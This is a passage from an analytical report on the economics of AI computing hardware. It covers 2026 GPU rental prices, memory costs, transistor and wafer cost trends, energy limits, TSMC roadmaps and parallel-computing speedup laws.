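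| H200, AWS | List | $4.33 | $4.98 (early 2026) | 15% |
| H100, Nebius | List | $3.85 | $4.50 (October 2026) | 17% |
| H200, Nebius | List | $4.50 | $5.40 (October 2026) | 20% |
| B200, Nebius | List | $7.15 | $8.50 (October 2026) | 19% |
| B300, Nebius | List | $7.85 | $9.50 (October 2026) | 21% |
| B200, Ornn | Spot, completed rentals | $6.38 (early September 2026) | $8.92 (early December 2026) | 40% |
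| B200, SemiAnalysis | Index of market prices | $5.52 (early September 2026) | $6.62 (early December 2026) | 20% |

Ornn's series started from $2.31 in early March, according to Tunguz (2026) in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, which would make the rise to December almost fourfold. That starting price probably reflects a thin market more than what most buyers could get. It was lower than the price of an H100 on a one-year contract that month, even though the B200 is a newer and faster chip. SemiAnalysis also saw customers competing that spring to pay $14 for B200 spot capacity at AWS.

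SemiAnalysis' $6.62 is the safer estimate of the current price level. Its index draws on many sellers, gives the big clouds more weight and filters out implausible jumps, though for the B200 it includes no survey of contracts. Advertised and actual prices for the same chip can also differ widely. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

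In late 2026, renters paid two to three times as much for a B200 as for an H100, so the newer chip saved them money only on programs that it sped up by more than that. Scarcity can therefore raise rental prices enough to cancel much of the saving from a better chip.

### The November falls

Some rents then fell. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late November, Ornn's price for the B300, a later Blackwell chip, was 24% below its mid-October peak, and its price for the B200 was about 9% below its early-November peak. SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.

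Contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell too, dropping 10% in November, SemiAnalysis found, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). This was the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. SemiAnalysis attributed it to new supply, not weaker demand. For most of the year, AI companies had reserved nearly all new chips in five-year deals, and too few shorter contracts were signed for their prices to mean much. Now an Nvidia programme is adding more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years. US export rules have also left about 300 megawatts in need of new tenants. A buyer can already reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027.

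Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that rental prices were falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast connections, and were still rising sharply for large, well-connected ones. He has an interest in saying so because SpaceX rents out GPUs, although it was also trying to rent GB300s for its own use at the time.

SpaceX's prices no longer show much of a premium for large customers. Google pays it $920 million a month under a deal that runs to June 2029, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Patel says the deal covers 110,000 chips, which works out at about $11.50 an hour for each chip. He took that as evidence that AI companies pay twice the spot price. By late November, SpaceX was charging small customers about the same rate as it charged Google.

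### The memory shortage

Memory has risen in price more than any chip in the table. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 were heading for about four times their level of a year earlier for LPDDR5, which phones use, and about five times for DDR5, which PCs use. AI servers need both. AI chips also carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these stacks made up 63% of the chips' component costs, up from 52% in early 2024.

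Here the cost of building a computer did go up, but much of the increase is still profit for sellers. Memory makers' own costs can hardly have risen fivefold in a year, and SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by far more than the extra cost of the memory. For a while, higher prices reduced supply, because some cloud companies responded by delaying or abandoning new data centres, which left even fewer chips to rent.

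Phone and PC makers have to buy memory in the same market. If memory were a tenth of the cost of making a phone, a fourfold rise in its price would add 30% to that cost. The maker would have to charge more or fit less memory.

### Will supply catch up?

High rents give companies a strong reason to build. At early-December prices, a cloud company could recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), and leading chips stay useful for years. Parekh cites JPMorgan's June estimate that AI chip shipments will rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027.

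Forecasts of scarcity have failed before. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the following decade. All five got cheaper after inflation, as producers found new supplies and users found substitutes. Patel brings up the bet himself, but argues that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades and that chip supply responds much more slowly than mining does. He also expects the scarcity to be temporary, with computing eventually becoming cheap again once robots can turn sand and copper into computers.

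Companies could shorten that period by building much faster, but that would be very risky. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that the second phase alone of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and that nobody knows what the next expansion will earn. Much of the money already committed will also take time to have an effect. In a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel noted that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $600 billion that year. At rental prices, that would pay for almost 50 gigawatts of computing, far more than would open in 2026.

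One of Patel's readers compared AI with bitcoin mining. All miners share a fixed reward, so each new machine reduces what the others earn, until they barely cover their costs. When machines were scarce, the extra profit went to whoever controlled the supply, such as the chipmaker Bitmain. AI has no fixed reward, so high profits could last longer. They would still go to the companies that control the scarce part, whether that is EUV machines, memory or electricity, until those companies or their rivals expanded.

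### Cheaper models and weaker demand

Customers can also switch to cheaper AI. Several readers told Patel that open models, which anyone may download and run, do similar work for much less. Another reader answered that open models need chips too, so they would also cost more to run. Suppose a job takes one chip-hour on the best model, whose owner adds a $10 fee, and three chip-hours on a free open model. With chips at $3 an hour, the job costs $13 on the best model and $9 on the open one. At $20 an hour, it costs $30 on the best model and $60 on the open one. The more chips cost, the greater the advantage of a model that needs fewer chip-hours. That model need not be the newest, since a small model is often good enough for simple work.

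The prices of AI services are already falling, which counts against Patel's argument. From late August to late November, rents for B200 chips rose 48% while Anthropic's prices per unit of text fell 49%, according to Parekh. Together, these changes would cut a company's margin from 80% to 42%, unless it got more text out of each chip. Long contracts protect AI companies from some of the rise in rents, and better software probably did make their chips more productive, but they can't keep paying more for computing if they earn less from it each year.

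Lower prices encourage people to use more AI, but when the price halves, spending rises only if use more than doubles. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that use has surged while spending growth has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, found that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to offload servers they have rented.

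Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* takes the opposite view, that AI companies will use more efficient methods to do more and will buy even more chips. Market insiders don't see a fall in demand yet either. Сизов reports that staff at Ornn and another index company, Silicon Data, told TechCrunch that the new export rules had caused at most a small, one-time dip in the market for short rentals. The head of one cloud company thought that about a gigawatt of capacity might come back onto the market, too little, in his view, to cause a glut.

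### Signs that the rise is temporary

A fall in H100 rents alone wouldn't prove much, because old chips normally lose value when better ones arrive. If rents for large, well-connected clusters also fell for several months in 2027 while AI companies were still using more computing, that would show supply catching up. But if rents fell because AI companies were letting leases lapse without replacing them, the cause would be weak demand, and builders would soon cut back.

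Prices for later delivery may give an earlier signal. In April 2026, some buyers were paying more than the current rate to secure future capacity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By November, SpaceX was offering about 50,000 H200s, which Anthropic had decided not to keep, at around $5 an hour for early 2027. Parekh notes that this was 23% below the market price at the time. One company with spare chips to rent out is weak evidence, but if similar discounts spread to new Blackwell chips, sellers would no longer be expecting the shortage to last. Memory prices would also have to fall, because otherwise new servers would stay expensive even after the rental companies' margins had shrunk.

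## Whether chips still get cheaper to make

Even without a shortage, chips can't sell for long at less than they cost to make. That cost fell for decades because each new process node made transistors smaller and cheaper. Many people in the industry think this stopped more than ten years ago.

### What a transistor costs

Factories make chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across, and they charge chip designers by the wafer. The designer's cost is then:

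Cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (chips per wafer × yield × transistors per chip)

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the area of an H100 as 814 square millimetres, so about 63 fit on a wafer. Epoch AI puts the price of a wafer on a closely related process at $17,000 and the most likely yield, the share of chips that work, at 60% for chips this large. At those figures, about 38 chips per wafer work, so each costs roughly $450, or about $5.60 per billion transistors. The analyst Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, gets a similar figure, about $5.40, for a large AI chip on TSMC's N5 process.

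Wafers have become much more expensive. TechSpot reports prices of roughly $3,000 for a 28nm wafer in 2014 and more than $30,000 for a 2nm one. At those prices and equal yields, a 2nm chip needs about ten times as many transistors in the same area to keep the cost per transistor the same.

### Why wafers cost more

Smaller features require more processing steps, new materials and more complex tools. Below 28nm, factories had to print the finest layers in two passes because the light they used could not produce such thin lines in a single pass. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines removed some of those extra passes, but each machine costs about $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*.

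Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at N2, TSMC's 2nm process. Spread evenly over the three million wafers made in five years, this cost comes to $5,300 per wafer at N5 and $9,300 to $10,000 at N2. The increase accounts for about a third of the $13,000 gap between Epoch AI's wafer price and the reported price at N2. The rest must come from the extra steps, research and TSMC's profit.

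Factories also reuse less of their old equipment when they move to a new node. They kept 60% to 70% of it at the last major change, but Bajarin says the share is now collapsing because the newest transistors have a different shape and the latest chips take their power from the back.

Some of the recent increase is due to demand. In mid-2026 TSMC raised the price of some 3nm wafers by up to 15%, according to 董, in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, and it plans to charge up to 10% more even for 28nm. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports a 2027 rise of 5% to 10% on advanced nodes, plus another 10% to 15% for customers who want more capacity than they first ordered. *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (TechNews, 2026) attributes the basic increase to more expensive materials, equipment and overseas factories, but the premium for extra capacity seems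 to reflect scarcity. Either way, a designer who stays on the same process pays that much more per transistor, because density hasn't changed.

### Did the fall stop at 28nm?

Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, called 28nm the last node of Moore's law in March 2014. His post, which Design & Reuse listed as *28 nm* (2014), drew on Gordon Moore's 1965 paper, which discussed the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. Or-Bach took this to mean that the law ends when shrinking transistors no longer makes them cheaper, even if they keep shrinking. He expected most designs to cost more on later nodes.

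Nearly ten years later, Milind Shah of Google said in a course at IEDM, a major annual conference on chip technology, that the cost per transistor had been flat since the 28nm generation. Each generation had previously cut it by about 30%. Or-Bach presents this as confirmation of his forecast. His company sells an alternative to shrinking transistors, so he has an interest in the claim, but Shah's employer buys advanced chips and has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

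Intel disagreed at the time. Holt (2016), then head of Intel's manufacturing, wrote in *Moore's Law* that the cost per unit of area was rising faster than before, but so was density, so the cost per transistor had stayed on its old trend at 14nm. Or-Bach (2015), in *Intel -- The Litmus Test*, noted that Intel's chart showed the fall in cost per transistor speeding up at 14nm and 10nm. Both sides could be partly right, because Intel was describing costs in its own factories, while most other companies pay the price a manufacturer charges.

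The cost per transistor also depends on the density assumed. The website Live in the Future divides estimated wafer prices by the highest density each process allows, and finds that the cost of a billion transistors fell from $2.77 at 28nm to $0.97 at 3nm. These figures are rough because the wafer prices come from press reports and consultants. Its 5nm figure, $1.32, is less than a quarter of the $5.60 per billion transistors for an H100. The H100 figure is higher partly because the chip has 98 million transistors per square millimetre when the process allows up to 171 million, four in ten chips fail, and rectangular chips waste the edge of a round wafer.

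If real chips fall further short of the maximum possible density with each node, the cost per transistor falls much less in practice than on paper. The wafer price rose 5.7-fold between 28nm and the H100's process. The H100's actual density is 6.4 times the maximum at 28nm, which would make its transistors only 12% cheaper. That is close to Shah's flat line, but it understates the fall because real 28nm chips also fell short of their maximum density.

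Some buyers acted as if Or-Bach was right. One reader of the Tom's Hardware article quotes Eben Upton of Raspberry Pi, which makes cheap small computers, as saying in 2019 that 28nm had the lowest cost per transistor and probably would continue to. The next Raspberry Pi moved to a smaller node anyway, presumably for speed. So there is good evidence that the fall in cost per transistor slowed sharply after 28nm, but weaker evidence that it stopped.

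### From 3nm to 2nm

Whether chips get cheaper to make at the latest step, from 3nm to 2nm, depends heavily on wafer prices that nobody outside the industry can check. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) collects two press reports that both put a 2nm wafer at about $30,000 but disagree about the price of a 3nm wafer. One gives $20,000 for the 3nm wafer and an increase of at least 50%, while the other gives $25,000 to $27,000 and an increase of 10% to 20%.

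TSMC publishes its own density figures. Its N2P process, a version of N2, fits 20% more logic (the circuits that compute) into the same area than its N3E process does. The gain is only 15% for a typical chip, which TSMC defines as half logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuits, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*. The densities in the Live in the Future table imply a gain of 23%.

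| Rise in wafer price | Density up 15% | Density up 20% | Density up 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4% | −8% | −11% |
| 20% | +4% | 0% | −2% |
| 50% | +30% | +25% | +22% |

The table gives the change in cost per transistor if yields are equal. The smaller price rise is more likely to be right, because 董 was still reporting it in August 2026, almost a year later. With that rise and TSMC's figure for a whole chip, the cost per transistor changes by between −4% and +4%. Yields are usually lower on a new process, so early chips probably cost more per transistor than this.

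Bajarin is much more pessimistic. In his model, the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip roughly doubles over three generations, from $5.40 at N5 to about $11 at A16, TSMC's follow-up to N2. He is more confident that costs are rising than he is of the exact amounts, which do look high. TSMC's figures imply that A16 fits about 1.6 times as many transistors as N5 into the same area of a typical chip. For the cost per transistor to double at equal yields, an A16 wafer would have to cost more than $50,000, far more than anyone reports for N2. His model must therefore assume that yields drop a lot or that big AI chips gain less density than TSMC promises. Either is possible, but only subscribers can see his full method or the figures in the more detailed cost model behind TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026).

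### More arithmetic from each transistor

AI chips have kept improving through all this because designers have found ways to get more arithmetic out of each transistor. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and takes 1.83 billion steps a second. At ordinary 32-bit precision, it has 2.2 million transistors for each operation it completes in a step. The same chip, with the same manufacturing cost, needs only 148,000 per operation when its matrix units work on 16-bit numbers.

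Part of the gain comes from using fewer bits, as Dally's breakdown showed. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors. The count grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800.

The other part comes from giving more of the chip to arithmetic. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of an H100's transistors serve 16-bit operations. A third would be about 49,000 transistors per operation, ten times what the multiplier alone needs. The rest of these transistors move and store numbers and control the sequence of steps. Designers can reduce this overhead by making chips that do fewer kinds of work, but they can't remove all of it.

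Smaller transistors also bring some benefit even when they are no cheaper. N2P runs 18% faster than N3E at the same power. If the cost per transistor stayed flat and a new node arrived every three years, gains of that size would add about 6% a year to the speed a dollar of silicon buys. Any further gain has to come from better designs or from cheaper parts elsewhere in the product.

### Memory that no longer shrinks

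A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in SRAM, a fast memory built from transistors on the chip itself. SRAM has almost stopped shrinking, though Or-Bach's claim that it stopped at 5nm is slightly too strong. According to Lammers, a TSMC manager said SRAM density was 38.1 megabits per square millimetre at N2, up from 32 at N5. Density rose 19% while the reported wafer price rose from about $17,000 to $30,000, so each megabit of on-chip memory now costs nearly 50% more.

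This makes it wasteful to put large memories on the newest process. Designers can instead build them on an older, cheaper process and attach them to the logic, as AMD does with its stacked cache.

### The cost of joining chips

Splitting a processor into several smaller chips, or chiplets, saves money because each part can use the manufacturing process that suits it and a defect ruins only one small piece. AMD builds its Ryzen and EPYC processors this way. But moving data between chiplets takes more power, and joining them costs money. Tom's Hardware also points out that small companies may struggle with the engineering.

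AI chips need the most elaborate packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes CoWoS, a TSMC process that places the logic and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* shows how this affects production costs.

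| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Good parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 |
| Two logic chips | $900 |
| Everything else | $500 |

The third row is high because nobody can recover the parts from a failed package. Each failure wastes $3,800 of working logic and memory. If one package in five fails, that adds $950 to the cost of each working package. Epoch AI's range for the row is wide, from $420 to $1,700, because Nvidia doesn't publish its packaging yields. Making the memory stacks involves the same problem. If each layer added to a stack succeeds 99% of the time, only 89% of 12-layer stacks will work.

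The cost of transistors now matters little for AI chips. If wafers cost 50% more, a B200 would cost about $560 more to make, after allowing for packaging losses. That is 9% of its production cost and less than 2% of the $30,000 to $40,000 that buyers reportedly pay. Memory matters more, and its price rose steeply in 2026. Packaging can get cheaper with practice, and Epoch AI says Blackwell's yields have already improved. The wafer price matters much more for an ordinary CPU or phone chip, which has no expensive memory in the package and sells for less.

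### How little energy an operation can use

Even a free chip would need electricity, which accounts for about 6 cents of the $0.72 that 10¹⁸ operations cost in the H100 example at the start of this report. If chips were free but no more efficient, computing would get only 11 times cheaper. Any larger fall would require less energy per operation or cheaper electricity.

Physics sets a minimum for the energy, known as the Landauer limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

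E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the ln 2, but the error is too small to affect their result.) Switching a gate in a modern chip takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 35,000 times the limit.

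Chips of the present kind can't get close to that limit. A transistor that used so little energy would flip at random from heat, so reliable ones need perhaps 10 to 100 times more. Chips also have to charge the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues add the two together:

Energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from one switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch charges one wire, with average length L and capacitance C per metre (how much charge it takes to raise the wire's voltage). V is the voltage. They give each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 for N and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for V, compared with about 0.7 volts today. In the middle of the ranges, the wires use about as much energy as the switches.

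Drawing values at random from these ranges gives a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. For 16-bit numbers, that is about 207 times as efficient as an H100, with a range of about 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation. GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. If that continued from the H100's release in 2022, GPUs would reach the central estimate in about 2043, or between 2037 and 2049 across that range.

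Energy efficiency may have more room to improve at 4 bits than at 16. Ho and colleagues assume that cutting numbers from 16 bits to 4 reduces energy use 16-fold, but in Nvidia's chips it has only quadrupled the speed. A chip that matched the H100's efficiency at 16 bits and was four times as efficient at 4 bits would still need a further improvement of more than 800 times to reach the 4-bit limit.

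A 207-fold gain would cut the electricity for 10¹⁸ operations to about three hundredths of a cent. If hardware were free and power prices stayed the same, computing could then become about 2,300 times cheaper than in the H100 example, enough for prices to keep falling at a moderate rate for several more decades. The estimate covers only digital chips that throw away the energy used in every switch. It excludes analogue and optical computing, as well as reversible designs, which could in principle recover most of that energy but would require engineers to redesign the circuits from scratch.

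### A forecast based on the size of atoms

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tried to work out when GPUs would stop getting faster. Their model uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and explains speed using only transistor size and the number of cores. It assumes that both follow their past trends until they reach a limit. In the model, transistors can't shrink below 0.7nm, roughly the size of one silicon atom. The number of cores is limited by how few transistors can make a useful core, and no core had used fewer than 600,000.

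The median run of the model reaches the first limit in 2030 and the second in 2033. Progress stops between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Chips have now reached the bottom of that range. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090 graphics card of 2025 at about 105 trillion such operations a second, just over 10¹⁴. The far higher speeds advertised for AI chips come from matrix units and lower precision. The model leaves these out, so the higher speeds don't contradict its forecast. But the forecast is also much less useful as a result, because most of the progress in AI chips since 2022 has been of a kind the model doesn't cover.

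The forecast's deeper problem is its measure of size. It uses the name of the process node, on the grounds that names closely tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor in the past. But the number in the name can keep shrinking after transistors stop. The H100's process is nominally 4nm, yet its transistors are about 100nm apart. In an industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between gates (the parts that switch transistors on and off) shrinks only from 48nm to 38nm by 2037. Half of the model's runs put the limit at 1.5nm or above, and TSMC plans a node called A14, for 14 ångströms or 1.4nm, in 2028. If A14 is denser than N2, as TSMC promises, it will show that those runs set the limit too high, even though its transistors will still be far larger than an atom.

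The forecast could be wrong in either direction. Its model assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their old pace until they hit the limit, but rising costs could slow the shrinking much sooner. The model also leaves out stacking circuits on top of each other, which could add transistors without shrinking them. Density could still rise 20-fold to 100-fold, depending partly on whether stacking works, according to a 2021 analysis that the forecast cites.

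Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also wanted to forecast price-performance in *Predicting GPU Performance*, but they said on LessWrong that prices were too hard to predict. Their only cost figure, 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, seems to be a mistake. A chip at their limit would take three years to do that many operations, so the number per dollar would be hundreds or thousands of times lower, depending on the chip's price. They also cite Cotra, who expected the cost of computation to level off after falling about a millionfold from 2020. A fall that large is hard to reconcile with the energy estimate unless power gets much cheaper or a different kind of chip takes over.

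### What the roadmaps promise

TSMC, which takes about 73% of the revenue from making chips for other companies, has published plans to the end of the decade.

| Process | Planned production | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | Late 2026 | N2P | 8–10% faster | 15–20% lower | Up to 10% higher (whole chip) |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | Up to 15% faster | Up to 30% lower | Over 20% higher (logic) |
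| A13 and A12 | 2029 | – | – | – | – |

The 2029 dates come from TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei. He said in July 2026 that developing a new generation and bringing it to mass production now takes five to seven years (TechNews, *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場*, 2026). Tom's Hardware expects that in 2030 TSMC will start using a new type of EUV machine that prints finer lines, probably for a node called A10 or A11 (*TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*).

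Transistors will keep getting smaller, but slowly. A 20% gain in logic density between N2 in 2025 and A14 in 2028 is about 6% a year. TSMC's 7nm process had three times the logic density of its 16nm process, which came four years earlier according to the Live in the Future table. That is a gain of 32% a year. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) describes an industry in which enormous research efforts now produce small gains.

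None of these plans includes a price. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025) repeats a Taiwanese report that a 1.4nm wafer could cost up to $45,000, or 50% more than a 2nm one. At that price, if the wafer held 20% more transistors, each transistor would cost 25% more. If the transistors also ran 15% faster, the silicon for a given amount of computing would still cost about 9% more than at 2nm. It would cost less only if TSMC charged less than about $41,000 per wafer.

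Customers may pay the higher price anyway. Bajarin argues that AI companies now judge chips by how much work they do per watt, which makes sense where a data centre can't get a bigger power connection. If A14 cuts power use by the full 30%, the data centre could run about 43% more chips of the same speed on the same power supply.

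## How much parallel hardware helps real workloads

AI chips have improved mostly by doing more arithmetic at once. An H100 has nearly 17,000 units for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic in addition to its matrix units, and the largest clusters connect hundreds of thousands of chips. The owner pays for all of this hardware, so it makes computing cheaper only if real programs can keep enough of it busy.

### Faster is not always cheaper

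Suppose N identical machines finish a job S times as fast as one machine would. S is called the speedup. The buyer pays for N machines, but only for 1/S of the time, so:

Cost compared with one machine = N ÷ S

If ten identical machines finish a job ten times as fast as one, the job costs the same. If they finish it only five times as fast, it costs twice as much. Using ten machines makes the job cheaper only if the speedup exceeds ten, which occasionally happens, for example when the data are too large for one machine's fast memory but fit in the combined memory of ten.

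Paying extra for speed often makes sense. A weather forecast, for example, is useful only if it is finished before the weather it predicts. But paying for speed doesn't make computation cheaper.

### A job that stays the same size

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from extra CPU cores, applies to any number of machines. It goes back to a 1967 argument by the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl. Say the job takes one hour on one processor, and p is the share of that hour that goes on work a programmer can divide. On N processors, the divisible work takes p ÷ N of an hour and the rest still takes 1 − p. One hour divided by the new time gives the law as a formula:

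Speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ N]

The cost follows from dividing N by the speedup:

Cost compared with one processor = N × (1 − p) + p

If a program takes an hour on one processor and is 95% parallel, 57 minutes of its work can be divided among processors and three minutes cannot. On 1,024 processors, the 57 minutes shrink to about three seconds, but the other three minutes stay the same. The program runs 19.6 times as fast and costs 52 times as much as on one processor, because 1,023 of the processors are idle for 98% of the time. Even an unlimited number of processors could not make it more than 20 times as fast.

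The calculation assumes the buyer pays for every processor until the job ends. If other jobs can use the idle processors, much of the extra cost disappears.

### A job that grows with the machine

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories objected in 1988 that people with a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem. Suppose the three indivisible minutes stay the same, but the user gives the 1,024 processors 1,024 times as much divisible work. The job takes one hour again. A single processor would need 57 minutes × 1,024 for the divisible work, plus the same three minutes, or about 973 hours in all. This is Gustafson's law, where p is now the share of time that the parallel machine spends on divisible work:

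Scaled speedup = (1 − p) + N × p

| Processors | Speedup, same job | Cost, same job | Speedup, job grows | Cost per unit of work, job grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.15 times | 3.9 | 1.04 times |
| 16 | 9.1 | 1.75 times | 15.3 | 1.05 times |
| 64 | 15.4 | 4.2 times | 60.9 | 1.05 times |
| 1,024 | 19.6 | 52 times | 973 | 1.05 times |

The two laws are consistent. Three minutes is 5% of one hour but 0.005% of 973 hours, and Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 973 with that smaller share. The results differ because Gustafson assumes that the indivisible part doesn't grow when the job does.

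Gustafson and his colleagues Gary Montry and Robert Benner tested both cases by running programs for waves, fluids and the strength of structures on a machine with 1,024 processors. When the size of the problem was fixed, the machine was 502 to 637 times as fast as one processor, so the work took 1.6 to 2 times as much total processor time. When they gave each processor a fixed amount of work, the machine was 1,009 to 1,020 times as fast and used at most 1.5% more processor time.

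### Which programs resemble which case

Serving many users comes closest to Gustafson's case. Their requests are mostly independent, so a company with twice as many customers can run twice as many machines at about the same cost per request. SPEC's rate tests measure this kind of work.

Weather models suit parallel hardware less well than they seem to. A model divides the atmosphere into columns and calculates how each one changes over a short time step. Halving the distance between columns gives four times as many columns, which extra processors can share. But the model then also needs time steps half as long, and each step depends on the one before, so a forecast on four times as many processors would take twice as long. To meet the same deadline, the forecaster needs eight times the original number of processors. Each then handles half as many columns as before and spends more of its time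 exchanging results with neighbouring processors.

Training an AI model also proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips process different examples and then combine their corrections to the model. More examples per step can keep more chips busy, but beyond some number the extra examples improve the model little. Training has suited large clusters partly because developers kept building bigger models, which give every chip more work.

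A compiler, which turns source code into a form a machine can run, can translate thousands of files at once before a final stage joins them. This helps a company that rebuilds its whole product every night, but a programmer who has changed one file still has to wait for that file to be translated and for the final stage to finish.

A database can process many transactions at once, but those that change the same record must take turns. If every transaction spends 1% of its time updating one shared total, the database can process them at most 100 times as fast as it would one by one.

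### Where the savings come from

Adding identical machines seldom cuts the cost of a job, so to save money, parallel hardware has to be cheaper per operation than the processor it replaces. It can be cheaper partly because many simple units share the same control circuits. An Nvidia GPU sends each instruction to 32 parallel threads, so it fetches and decodes the instruction once for 32 calculations. A CPU core uses much of its area to predict and reorder instructions. The GPU's saving shrinks when threads need different instructions. If half of the 32 take one path through the program and half take another, the chip runs the two paths in turn, with half the units idle each time.

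The saving can be very large for suitable work. In a 2018 lecture, the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson gave the example of Google's first TPU, which ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput of a CPU and 80 times its energy efficiency (Peake, *AI Chip Architectures*).

Large production runs also spread the cost of design. At Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $80 million, design adds $5,300 to the cost of each chip in a run of 15,000, but only $100 in a run of 800,000. Broadcom shipped about that many TPUs in one quarter of 2026. Even a $1 billion design would add only $1,250 per chip in the larger run.

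The part of a program that can't run in parallel still limits how much parallel hardware helps, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a GPU server costs ten times as much per hour as a CPU server and runs the suitable parts of a program 100 times as fast. If those parts take up 95% of the program's running time on the CPU, the program finishes 17 times as fast on the GPU server and costs 40% less to run. If they take up 80%, it finishes nearly five times as fast but costs twice as much. At these prices, moving a program to the GPU server saves money only if the suitable parts take up more than about 91% of its CPU running time.

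### Bigger machines and cheaper ones

AI supercomputers have grown so fast that higher spending can be mistaken for cheaper computing. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 of these machines and fitted trends to the 57 that began operating between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
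|---|---|
| Peak performance at 16 bits | 2.5 times |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 times |
| Hardware cost, in 2025 dollars | 1.9 times |
| Power | 2.0 times |

Performance grew 2.5-fold a year and spending grew 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar grew about 32% a year. Over six years at these rates, performance would rise 244-fold and spending 47-fold, and each dollar would buy about five times as much performance. Most of the growth therefore came from bigger budgets.

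The 32% is close to the rates for individual chips, but it is weak confirmation of them. Pilz and colleagues estimated many of the costs by combining the number of chips with Epoch AI's data on chip prices, so the two results share much of their evidence. Their measure of performance also adds up the advertised speeds of all the chips, so it doesn't account for how well the chips work together.

The growth rate also depends on which machines one compares. Summit, the American government machine that led in 2019, had 27,648 chips. xAI's Colossus, which led in March 2025, had 200,000 much faster ones. Its peak speed was about 57 times Summit's, which works out to growth of only 1.9-fold a year. (Pilz and colleagues list Summit at ten times its real speed in a footnote, but their text correctly puts the gain at over 50 times.) The trend for the top ten is steeper because Summit was far ahead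 of most machines of its time.

Size alone doesn't seem to have made Colossus's hardware cheaper. It cost an estimated $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip, slightly more than SemiAnalysis' estimate of $31,250 per chip for a typical hyperscaler buying eight-chip servers. Some of the difference probably comes from the more expensive H200s in Colossus.

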